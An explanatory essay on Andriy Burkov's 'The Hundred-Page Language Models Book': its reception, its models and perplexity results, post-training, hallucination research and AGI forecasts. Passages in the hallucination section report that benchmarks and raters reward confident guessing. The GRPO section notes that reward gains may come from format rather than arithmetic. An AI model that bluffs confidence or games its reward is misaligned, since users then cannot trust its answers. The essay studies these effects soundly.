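# Andriy Burkov's "The Hundred-Page Language Models Book" and its view of what language models are

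## What is the book, who wrote it, and how did readers receive it?

*The Hundred-Page Language Models Book*, by Andriy Burkov, is a textbook on language models, the mathematical functions behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Burkov, a machine learning engineer in Quebec City, published it on 15 January 2025 through his own company, True Positive Inc. The book begins with elementary machine learning and works up to large language models, with equations and runnable Python code.

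In interviews over the following months, Burkov also expressed scepticism about software agents that do office work on their own and machines with human-level intelligence, both of which much of the AI industry was promising. It is an open question whether the book supports that scepticism, because someone can know exactly how a machine works and still guess wrongly about what it will be able to do.

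### The basic terms

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Burkov gave Jon Krohn, host of the Super Data Science Podcast, a simple example in *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025). Suppose that in a large collection of English, "horse" follows "she rides a" 100 times and "car" follows it 70 times. A program using these counts would continue the sentence with "horse". If no other word ever came next, it would give "horse" a probability of 100/170, about 59%, and "car" the remaining 41%. Burkov said phone keyboards still suggest words from counts like these because a neural network would be slow and excessive.

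The pieces of text, called tokens, may be whole words or parts of words, so a model might handle "horseback" as "horse" followed by "back". A model's parameters are the numbers that determine the probabilities it produces, and training means setting those numbers from examples. For the horse program, training is just counting. For a neural network, a training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over a great deal of text. A large language model, or LLM, has billions of parameters, and its makers train it on up to trillions of tokens.

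An agent here is a system built on an LLM that takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot gives one answer and stops. Burkov's most plausible example is a program that crawls the web, picks out documents relevant to a business, extracts the useful passages and sends a report to a decision-maker. Agency is the capacity to hold and pursue goals, and people disagree about whether a goal typed into the system's instructions counts. Writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways, and Burkov's first chapter treats it as another name for "truly human-level AI".

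### What the book covers and leaves out

The book has six chapters. The first covers machine learning basics and gives a short history of AI. The second covers ways to turn text into numbers, language models that work by counting, and evaluation methods. The third builds a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one token after another, and the fourth builds a transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs. The fifth covers LLMs themselves, including why size matters, how to adapt a finished model to a new task, how to write prompts, and why models produce hallucinations (plausible but false output). The sixth suggests further reading.

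"Hundred-Page" is the name of a series, and the book is longer than that. The bookseller Schweitzer lists the paperback at 158 pages, and in the PDF the index starts on page 201. Burkov told Krohn that he had not planned a second book on machine learning after his first hundred-page one, because it would have been "kind of a trick" on the reader. He decided that language models were a large enough subject for their own book.

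Burkov wrote for software developers, data scientists, machine learning engineers and "anyone curious about language models", but he assumes the reader can program. College mathematics helps, though he reviews what the book uses, starting with vectors and matrices. The full code is in online notebooks that run on Google Colab, which offers limited free computing power, so readers can train the small models without buying hardware.

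Burkov distributes the book on a principle he calls "read first, buy later". Anyone may download it, read it and pass it on, but those who find it valuable or keep using it must buy a copy. He argues in the preface that people who pay for a text before reading it can't know what they are getting. The copyright notice also forbids anyone to train machine learning models on the text without his written consent.

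In the preface, Burkov excludes three topics from the book. The first is training massive models across many machines. The second is production deployment, which covers serving a model to many users, monitoring it and controlling its cost. The third is guidance on commercial applications that handle user data or connect to a company's existing systems. These omissions are reasonable in a short textbook, but they matter to anyone who wants to use it to support his scepticism. When Burkov says that agents fail, he is mostly talking about products used by paying customers and software running on a company's internal network, both of which the book deliberately leaves out. Support for those opinions has to come from the general mechanism he explains or from his experience at work.

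### Burkov's career

Burkov grew up in Sevastopol and got online in 1998, at 18, when a stable connection there required a special phone line. He was soon writing scrapers, programs that check a website for new material and copy it. One of the first watched a site about computer games. He later took a doctorate at Université Laval in Quebec. His dissertation, about 15 years old at the time of the podcast, dealt with multi-agent decision-making, or how several programs should act when the result for each depends on what the others do. Those agents were not LLMs, but in both cases it is hard to find faults in a system of many independent parts, and Burkov uses this point when he criticises LLM agents.

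Burkov worked at Fujitsu and then joined WANTED Analytics, a Quebec City firm of about 30 people that collected job advertisements. The consultancy CEB bought the firm, Gartner bought CEB, and Gartner later sold the business as TalentNeuron. Burkov said he stayed with the business through these changes of ownership, and he now leads machine learning there.

The work has given Burkov experience with the difficulties of interpreting text. By his account, the company runs about 35,000 to 40,000 robots that download job postings, and for years his team's task was to interpret them. For example, a posting may ask for someone who must "excel in Word", where "Word" is a skill and "excel" is a verb, not the spreadsheet program. From about 2018, his team used early transformer models to make such distinctions. More recently, it has been building a system that writes the robots automatically and fully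 handles at least half of the websites. Burkov is a sceptic, but he uses language models in his job and has seen them replace a good deal of manual labour. He says he has also seen them disappoint outside demonstrations.

Most people know Burkov as an author. *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* came first, and during the Covid lockdowns he wrote a second book, on applying machine learning to business problems. When Krohn called these two and the language models book a trilogy, Burkov corrected him, calling them a "duology with a spin-off". In March 2025 his LinkedIn newsletter on AI had nearly 900,000 subscribers.

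### What readers made of it

The book's most prominent praise is also its least independent. On Burkov's Leanpub sales page, Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, calls the book "a gem of clarity" and says it cleared up his confusion about how machine learning works. The opening pages quote praise from the heads of Weaviate, MindsDB, Dataiku, Qdrant and LlamaIndex, which all make software for people who build with data and AI. Bob van Luijt of Weaviate calls the book "a masterpiece of concision". Andre Zayarni of Qdrant praises an "introduction to machine learning", which would describe Burkov's first book just as well. Authors and publishers choose which endorsements to print and leave out the lukewarm ones, and these companies benefit when more developers learn the subject. The quotations show that some well-informed people were willing to endorse the book.

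Tomáš Mikolov's foreword deserves a little more weight because he is a specialist. He created word2vec, a well-known method for turning words into lists of numbers, and showed in his doctoral thesis that neural language models could beat counting methods on large collections of text, which many researchers had thought impossible. He gives the book measured praise, calling it "a good start for anyone new to language modeling", but spends most of the foreword telling his own story.

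The fullest signed review is by Cornellius Yudha Wijaya, a data science assistant manager at Allianz Indonesia, who wrote for the data science site KDnuggets under the book's title. Wijaya admires how Burkov keeps to the core mechanisms without overwhelming the reader with detail, but says that anyone who wants to understand industrial-scale development, or to go deeper into a topic, will need other material. Most of the review summarizes the chapters in order. Wijaya does not report trying to run the code or check the derivations, so his review is better evidence of what the book contains than of whether it teaches well.

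Ordinary readers were favourable too. On 1 June 2026 the book had 74 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers score books:

| Stars | Ratings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 39 |
| 4 | 23 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

The ratings average about 4.3, and 84% are four or five stars. The sample is small and consists of people who chose a technical book, some because they had liked the author's earlier ones. Few wrote reviews, and those who did tend to single out the transformer chapter. On 16 January 2025, the day after publication, one reader called it the best reference they had found. In August 2025 Xianshun Chen praised the concise writing and the inclusion of the older counting and recurrent models. Maria wrote in November 2025 that the book was "very shallow and unprofessionally written", without giving an example, and in May 2026 Ryan Wilkinson found it harder to follow than the first *Hundred-Page*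 book. An enthusiastic review from the same month praises practical tips on handling missing data, but the table of contents doesn't list that subject, so the reviewer may well have had a different book in mind.

The reseller Desertcart shows seven more customer reviews. All are glowing, the reviewers' names are masked, and the site doesn't indicate how the reviews were selected. One opens with van Luijt's exact phrase about a masterpiece of concision, which suggests how easily sales copy ends up in customer reviews. As evidence of the book's quality, these reviews add almost nothing to the Goodreads ratings.

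Across all these sources, readers consistently praise the book for being short and for putting the mathematics next to code they can run.

The main complaint is that the book covers training too briefly, and its contents bear this out. A Goodreads reader named Adam wrote in September 2025 that the fundamentals were solid but that he wanted more about the phases of training and the data used in them, even in an introduction, though he granted that space was tight. An unsigned review on PrometheusRoot is harsher, calling the treatment of training data thin enough to mislead. A language model may have written that review, so it can't count as another reader's experience, but its claim is easy to check. Burkov covers parameter count, context length, training data and computing power together in seven pages. Chapter six, which includes entries on aligning models to human preferences, advanced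 reasoning and security, is six pages long. Readers will learn how a transformer computes its next token, but much less about how a leading laboratory turns one into a product.

Burkov has since filled part of the gap. Two Desertcart reviewers mention that he added material online after publication about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. One of them connects the addition with the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the printed book gives little help with the methods that have since done much to make LLMs better at long tasks and that directly affect what agents can do.

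Translations and courses are better evidence of a book's market than of its quality. A German edition, *Language Models kompakt*, translated by Frank Langenau, appeared in August 2025, so at least one outside publisher expected the book to sell. The "12 languages" in the advertising refer to Burkov's first book, and the statement that universities use his work as textbooks is about his "previous books". Burkov and Leanpub made *The Hundred-Page Language Models Course* themselves from the book, adding 6 quizzes, 27 exercises and about three hours of video. Burkov light-heartedly describes it as being for people whose employers would rather pay for a course than for time spent reading.

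These endorsers and reviewers all judge the book as a textbook, not as an argument about AGI or the dangers of AI. One Desertcart customer praises Burkov for identifying the limitations of language models, but as an example of honest teaching. The boldest idea about machine intelligence in the opening pages is Mikolov's. He recalls that he came to language modelling to improve his data compression algorithms, but soon also saw it as a possible way towards the "super-intelligence" he dreamed of talking to. Burkov expresses his own scepticism elsewhere, in the conversation with Krohn and in a Leanpub Podcast interview, *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Language Models Book & Course* (2025), where he explains why he thinks the excitement about AGI is premature.

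## How does the book get from counting words to a large language model?

On the book's sales page, Burkov promises that readers will build and train three kinds of language model in Python: one that counts words, a recurrent neural network and a transformer. They differ in how much of the earlier text they can use and in how well they handle word combinations absent from their training data.

### Counting words

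In chapter 2, Burkov builds a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it by dividing one count by another:

Pr(third word | first two words) = count of all three words in a row / count of the first two in a row

Suppose "language models" occurs 200 times in the training text and "language models rock" occurs 50 times. The probability of "rock" after "language models" is then 50/200, or 0.25.

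If the training text doesn't contain "language models sing", the formula gives "sing" a probability of 0/200, or zero. Any sentence containing the phrase also gets zero, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Burkov's remedy is backoff, in which the program checks how often "sing" follows "models" when the trigram is missing. If that pair is missing too, it uses the overall frequency of "sing", after adding one to every word's count so that no word gets a probability of zero.

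Burkov trains this model on 90% of the Brown Corpus, a collection of over a million words of American English published in 1961, and keeps the rest for testing. The program continues "the best place to" with "live" and "i will build a" with "wall". These guesses are sensible, but the model bases them on only the previous two words. Longer n-grams quickly take up too much memory, so count models rarely go beyond five words. New words are a problem too. If "COVID-19" is missing from the training text, the model can use only "is a" to predict what follows "according to WHO, COVID-19 is a".

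### Measuring the models

Burkov compares models using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a text. His example is the eight-word sentence "We are evaluating a language model for English". Suppose a model gives the words, in order, probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.25. Their product is 0.00000225, or about 1 in 444,000. The perplexity is the eighth root of 444,000, which is about 5.1. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about five equally likely words.

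A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A model that treated every word in its vocabulary as equally likely would have a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary. Programs get the same result by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities and then taking the exponential, which avoids multiplying thousands of tiny numbers:

perplexity = exp(average of −log Pr(each token | the tokens before it))

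On the Brown text that Burkov kept for testing, the trigram model's perplexity is 299.06.

### The recurrent network

In a table of counts, "horse" and "pony" are unrelated entries. A neural network starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens used in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings. What the network learns from sentences about horses can then help it with a sentence about ponies, even one unlike anything in the training text.

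The network in chapter 3 is of a type that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990. It processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, another list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token changes the state:

new state = tanh(W × token's embedding + U × old state + b)

W and U are grids of parameters, b is a list of parameters, and tanh maps every result to a value between −1 and 1. The state starts as all zeros. Burkov stacks two of these layers and adds a final one that scores every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

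Burkov's training example is "We train a recurrent neural network as a language model." The tokenizer splits it into 12 tokens, dividing "recurrent" into "rec" and "urrent". The network predicts each token after the first, so the sentence yields 11 predictions. If the network gives "train" a probability of 0.1 after "We", the loss for that prediction is −log(0.1), or 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so it also lowers perplexity on the training text.

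The hidden state can in principle carry information from the first word to the last, but in practice the information fades because the network rewrites the same 128 numbers at every token. If each rewrite preserved 80% of a word's influence, only about 0.1% would remain after 30 tokens. Real networks don't lose information at a constant rate, but this is roughly what Burkov means when he writes that the state gradually "forgets" earlier tokens.

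The recurrent network reaches a perplexity of 72.41 (Chapter 4 gives 72.23, a negligible difference). Its sentences are coherent for only a few words at a time. In one sample, the President refuses to comment on "the best news in the five on BBC".

### The transformer

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and combines these lists directly, so information from 30 tokens back doesn't have to pass through 30 updates. It combines them using self-attention. In chapter 4, Burkov works through the calculation by hand for the word "train" in the input "we train a transformer".

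First, three grids of parameters turn each token's embedding into three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much each token contributes, and the values hold what it contributes. The rest goes as follows:

1. Multiply the query for "train" by each token's key, entry by entry, and add up the products. In the example, the four scores are 4.90, 17.15, 9.80 and 12.25.
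2. Divide the scores by the square root of the key's length. The keys have six entries, so the divisor is about 2.45 and the scores become 2, 7, 4 and 5. Without this step, longer keys would produce larger scores, which can stall training.
3. Apply a mask that replaces the scores for "a" and "transformer" with minus infinity, because those tokens come after "train".
4. Apply softmax. The masked tokens get a weight of zero, "we" gets e²/(e² + e⁷), or about 0.0067, and "train" gets e⁷/(e² + e⁷), or about 0.9933.
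5. Add up the values in those proportions: 0.0067 of the value for "we" plus 0.9933 of the value for "train".

The mask prevents the network from copying the answer during training instead of learning to predict it. Without the mask, "transformer" would get a weight of about 0.11 and "a" about 0.04, even though "a" is the token the model has to predict after "train".

Burkov's transformer performs eight of these calculations in parallel, each with its own parameters, and passes the combined result for each token through a small ordinary neural network. These steps make up a decoder block, and his model has two such blocks. Self-attention alone does not account for the order of earlier words, so the model also rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The angle between a rotated query and a rotated key then reflects the distance between their tokens.

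Another addition lets a transformer stack many blocks. During training, the correction that reaches an early layer depends on the product of the weights in the layers after it. With 32 layers and weights of 0.5, that product is about 0.0000000002, and the early layers stop learning. A transformer therefore adds each layer's input to its output, which gives the correction a route around the layer. In Burkov's small example with two weights of 0.5, this raises the factor multiplying the correction from 0.25 to 2.25.

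The transformer reaches a perplexity of 55.19. It also writes smoother sentences, such as "The President's office said the government had 'no intention of making any mistakes'".

### How fair is the comparison?

| Model | Training text | Unit of prediction | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram counts | Brown Corpus, about 1 million words | Whole words | None (stored counts) | 299.06 |
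| Recurrent network | Online news, about 25 million tokens | Words and parts of words | 8.3 million | 72.41 |
| Transformer | The same news | Words and parts of words | 8.6 million | 55.19 |

The biggest drop is from 299 to 72, and Burkov presents it as an improvement over counting. But the two models trained on different kinds of text, and the network had about 25 times as much. The tests also differed, because each model had to predict text from its own collection. The news text replaces digits with "#", which makes numbers easier to predict.

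Perplexity also depends on the unit of prediction, because it is averaged per token. Suppose a model gives a whole word a probability of 1/300. If a tokenizer splits the word in two and the model gives each half a probability of about 1/17, the word is as hard to predict as before, but the perplexity falls from 300 to 17. Most common words stay whole, so the real effect is smaller. If the news text averaged 1.3 tokens per word, the recurrent network's 72 would equal about 260 per word, and the transformer's 55 about 184. The 1.3 is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that much of the apparent gain could come from the tokenizer.

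An error in the counting code has the opposite effect. Burkov's definition requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens to add up to 1, but his backoff code doesn't ensure this. He explains the code with a tiny training text: "Language models are powerful. Language models are useful." Here "are" always follows "language models", so the code gives it a probability of 1. But it also gives "language" and "models" 3/13 each, and "powerful" and "useful" 2/13 each, for a total of about 1.77. A proper backoff method reduces the probabilities of phrases found in the training text to leave some probability for the others. Probabilities that are too high make perplexity too low, so the figure of 299.06 makes the trigram model look better than it is. Dividing by the total would raise the figure, although a better backoff method might lower it again.

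Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the neural network. Mikolov's doctoral research is better evidence. In the foreword, he recalls that neural models outperformed n-grams by more as the amount of training data grew.

The comparison between the recurrent network and the transformer is much better controlled. Both train for one pass over the same news text, with the same tokenizer, embedding length, number of layers and 30-token limit. The transformer's perplexity is about 24% lower. Burkov calls the parameter counts comparable, but about 8.2 million parameters in each model belong to two large tables, one that turns tokens into embeddings and one that turns the final result into scores. Between those tables, the recurrent network has about 66,000 parameters and the transformer about 395,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having six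 times as many parameters to process the context, rather than from self-attention. On the other hand, the 30-token limit gives the transformer little chance to benefit from its direct access to distant words. Burkov similarly writes that its real strengths appear with larger models, longer contexts and more data.

### Making it large

In chapter 5, Burkov compares his small transformer with several downloadable LLMs. The largest is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

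| | Burkov's transformer | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder blocks | 2 | 126 |
| Numbers per token | 128 | 16,384 |
| Parameters | 8.6 million | 405 billion |
| Context, in tokens | 30 | 128,000 |
| Training time | A few hours on one GPU | About 40 million GPU-hours for the whole Llama 3.1 series |

Burkov's rule for the size of a transformer explains most of the difference. The number of parameters in the blocks is proportional to the number of blocks and to the square of the embedding length. Llama has 63 times as many blocks as the small model, and its embeddings are 128 times as long. Multiplying the small model's 395,000 block parameters by 63 and by 128² gives about 408 billion, which is close to Llama's actual size. The match is partly luck, since Llama's blocks differ in their details, but it shows that the two models have basically the same design. The small model is unusual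 in having about 95% of its parameters in the two vocabulary tables, compared with roughly 1% in Llama.

The training text grows as well, from Burkov's 25 million tokens to 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5, a Chinese family of models. Long contexts require a lot of computation because self-attention compares every token with every other. A text of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million scores in each attention layer, and doubling the length quadruples that number. Developers therefore usually pretrain on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and lengthen them in a later stage. Burkov argues that scale gives models a deeper understanding of the context, but the task throughout pretraining is still to predict the next token.

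A model trained only on that task tends to continue a request instead of answering it. Burkov shows this with two versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters. He asks both to "Continue the list: apple, orange, tomato." The pretrained version writes about healthy fruits and vegetables and then keeps repeating one sentence. The version tuned to follow instructions continues the list with banana, grapefruit, strawberry, pineapple and blueberry.

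Burkov credits the change to supervised finetuning, in which the model trains on sample requests and good answers. It still learns to predict the next token, but the loss counts only the tokens in the answers. In his view, finetuning "unlocks" knowledge and skills that the model acquired in pretraining. The Gemma example can't isolate this effect, because Google did the tuning and the chapter doesn't describe how. Burkov's own experiment with GPT-2, a much smaller model from OpenAI, shows it more clearly. When he asks the pretrained model who the President of the United States is, it keeps repeating that the President is the President. After finetuning on about 500 examples, it answers the question, though its answer, "George W. Bush", is out of date.

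Finetuning can also teach a narrower task. Burkov trains GPT-2 to label short texts with one of six emotions, and it gets 94.15% of the test examples right. A simple classifier based on which words and word pairs appear gets 89.10%.

### Reinforcement learning

Supervised finetuning needs answers written by a person or another model, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. In chapter 6, Burkov briefly explains that people rank a model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the LLM to get higher predicted scores. The next entry, on advanced reasoning, mentions training models to write out their steps but doesn't explain how reinforcement learning can do that.

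According to *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), from the PyTorch project, whose software library Burkov uses, LLMs learn to plan, use a browser and check their own code in post-training, the stages after pretraining. The guide also notes that post-training gets surprisingly little coverage compared with pretraining and the basics of transformers. Readers noticed the same imbalance in Burkov's book.

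Post-training includes supervised finetuning, so this doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because, as Diehl explains in *Training Small R1-like Reasoning Models*, DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, using simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. The model began to write out its reasoning even though nobody had given it worked solutions to imitate. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, describes a wider shift in research from using reinforcement learning to match human preferences to using it to improve reasoning.

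The material Burkov added online after publication includes a tutorial on GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. The Chinese developer site CSDN reproduces much of the tutorial and explains the method with a simple sum. Suppose a model gives three answers to "What is 2 + 3?" The answer "5" scores 1, "6" scores 0, and "2 + 3 = 5" scores 2 because it also shows the working. GRPO subtracts the average score, 1, and divides by the standard deviation, also 1 here, which gives the answers relative scores of 0, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens in the third answer more likely and those in the second less likely, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

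Burkov applies this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model earns 2 points for an exact match with the correct answer and 1.5 for the right number in a different format. It can earn up to 0.8 more for placing its reasoning and answer between the required tags. DataFunTalk's *Implementing GRPO from Scratch with Distributed Reinforcement Learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct* reports that accuracy rose from 23.33% to 90%.

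Those percentages correspond to 7 and 27 correct answers out of 30, so the test was probably small. The scoring code also marks a correct answer wrong if it isn't between the tags, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning where to put its answer rather than from better arithmetic.

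## What does the book say about understanding, error and human-level AI?

Burkov writes in the preface that language models are, at their core, "just mathematical functions". He adds that theory doesn't convey their true potential, and that readers need to build the models to see how their abilities grow with scale. At the end of chapter 4, he tells readers that they "now understand the mechanics" but must work with a large model to appreciate what it can do.

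### Three meanings of "understood"

Calling a language model a mathematical function could mean that people understand how it was trained. It could also mean that they understand the computation it has learned, or that it does nothing beyond word statistics. These claims are easy to confuse because they go together in very simple models. In chapter 1, Burkov fits a straight line to the areas and prices of three houses and gets this rule, with prices in thousands of dollars:

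price = 2.58 × area in square metres − 91.76

Anyone who follows the fitting also understands that each extra square metre adds $2,580. Training adjusted the 8.6 million parameters of Burkov's transformer on the same principle, but those numbers don't come with meanings a reader could look up.

The book explains the training procedure thoroughly, but Burkov says the computation a model learns stays opaque. If a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it will produce a fluent explanation. He calls such explanations "post-hoc rationalizations", plausible text that may not match the process behind the answer, and considers this a serious problem in medicine and law. His description fits explanations requested after the answer. When a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, so they can change the result. Burkov notes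 in chapter 6 that writing out steps can greatly improve performance in mathematics and logic. The steps may still be an incomplete record of the computation.

Burkov's main example suggests that large models do more than reproduce word statistics, and he never claims otherwise. The example is a short passage on the gene-editing technique CRISPR-Cas9. It explains how an enzyme cuts DNA and triggers the cell's repair mechanisms, and breaks off at "which scientists can exploit to". A good LLM might continue with "insert new genetic material" or "delete unwanted genes". Burkov argues that choosing "insert" or "delete" over a vague word like "change" takes a "deeper understanding" of gene editing, beyond the surface patterns in a count-based model. Elsewhere he puts "understand" in quotation marks, so he may not mean understanding in the human sense.

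The CRISPR passage is an illustration rather than a test, because many articles on gene editing contain similar sentences and a model could have picked up the wording from them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example of what counting can't do. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", while the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model predicts from only the previous two words, "out of", so it must make the same prediction for both. If it gives "her" a probability of 70% and "his" 30%, it will be wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% on the second, or half the time on average. No other split does better. A transformer can also use the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence.

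A transformer also learns only regularities in text, though longer and more complicated ones. Those regularities include the facts of gene editing, so we can no longer infer what the model can't do from the description "just statistics".

### Does something unexpected happen at scale?

Burkov writes that with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that could hold a conversation and follow elaborate instructions, it became clear that "something unexpected happens" once a model is large enough and has trained on enough text. To show how surprising this was, he quotes Alex Graves, who built one of the best language models of the early 2010s. Graves thought a bigger network might write more realistic text, but it seemed to him "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine with no experience of the world.

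Researchers have since argued about how sudden such changes are. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities as emergent if smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer jumps from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

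This reply explains why a graph might bend sharply, but it doesn't show that the abilities are unreal. A user who needs the whole answer to be right will still find only the larger model useful.

Size also only partly explains LLMs' abilities. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 is weak evidence for a threshold in parameter count, because OpenAI also changed the training, and Burkov names supervised finetuning as the second cause of LLMs' abilities. A 2025 example better separates the effects of size and training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Part of V3's difficulty is that it receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by further training the same base model without increasing its size, spells out the word letter by letter and reliably gets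 the right answer, 1.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Burkov writes that hallucinations are "by design". Developers train a model to predict a token that fits the context, whether or not the result is true. No training text covers every fact, so the model fills gaps with something plausible. Burkov asked a widely used chatbot about the "Blockchain Quantum Neural Network", which doesn't exist, and got a two-page explanation of how it works. Models also learn falsehoods from the internet, he adds, and because they write one token at a time, an early mistake can lead to more.

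Burkov's main remedy for hallucinations is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. He also suggests finetuning on specialist documents, checking answers with a second model and having people review important output. As a warning, he cites Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A small claims court ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars. Burkov concludes that these measures can reduce hallucinations but can't eliminate them "with current LLM technology".

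Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining produces errors, and they prove how many to expect in certain cases. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least:

2 × (share of statements it sorts wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The second term is tiny for a question about a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only guess which statements about it are true. It gets about half the statements wrong, so the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

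They estimate how many such facts are missing using Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how many haven't appeared at all. If 20% of birthday facts occur only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

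This supports Burkov's point about gaps in knowledge but not his emphasis on writing one token at a time. The proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of its training text, however it produces its output. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a model can hallucinate without having learned from false statements, though false statements on the internet make the problem worse.

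The larger disagreement is about what happens after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to every other question and never hallucinate. It would be of little use as a chatbot, but it shows that a system can avoid false answers by declining to answer.

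They argue that the way developers test models discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right was still worth making. They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be to answer and penalizing mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

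Other researchers are closer to Burkov. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucination is unavoidable and that tests add to it by rewarding guesses. It also attributes some hallucination to the people who rate answers during training, who often prefer confident answers to hesitant ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on nonexistent concepts, much as Burkov did with his imaginary neural network, and finds that models respond to these much as they do to rare real concepts. That fits his explanation, since a model's knowledge has the most gaps on rare subjects.

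"By design" is therefore a fair description of pretraining if it means that errors follow from the training goal, not that anyone wanted them. The phrase is misleading about finished products because developers can decide how strongly to reward a model for answering "I don't know", a choice Burkov doesn't discuss in his section on hallucinations. Whether a model can gauge its own knowledge well enough to give that answer when it should is a separate question.

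### Is AGI always 25 years away?

In chapter 1, Burkov recalls that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He then presents a figure to illustrate that, decade after decade, AGI "remained roughly 25 years on the horizon". Later in the chapter he writes that such predictions have consistently failed. When the book came out in January 2025, that could be true only of 25-year forecasts made before 2000, because later ones hadn't come due.

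Studies of past forecasts find some truth in the pattern. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of 62 that they classed as expert predictions, 21, or 34%, fell 16 to 25 years ahead. They called this weak evidence of a preference for such dates, and forecasts often differed by fifty years. They also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions and not whether they were experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again:

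| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The habit exists, mostly among futurists and people working on AGI, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions don't fit it. Famous predictions probably make it look stronger than it is. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that early dates are more likely to be published. But in a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, according to AI Impacts, almost all expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, and many expected fifty or more.

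Forecasts made in 2026 disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, which is 24 years away and closely fits Burkov's pattern. But the same forecast put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance on later than 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

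Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect much faster progress. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In November they forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard of skill is higher than the panel's, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain why their date is so much earlier.

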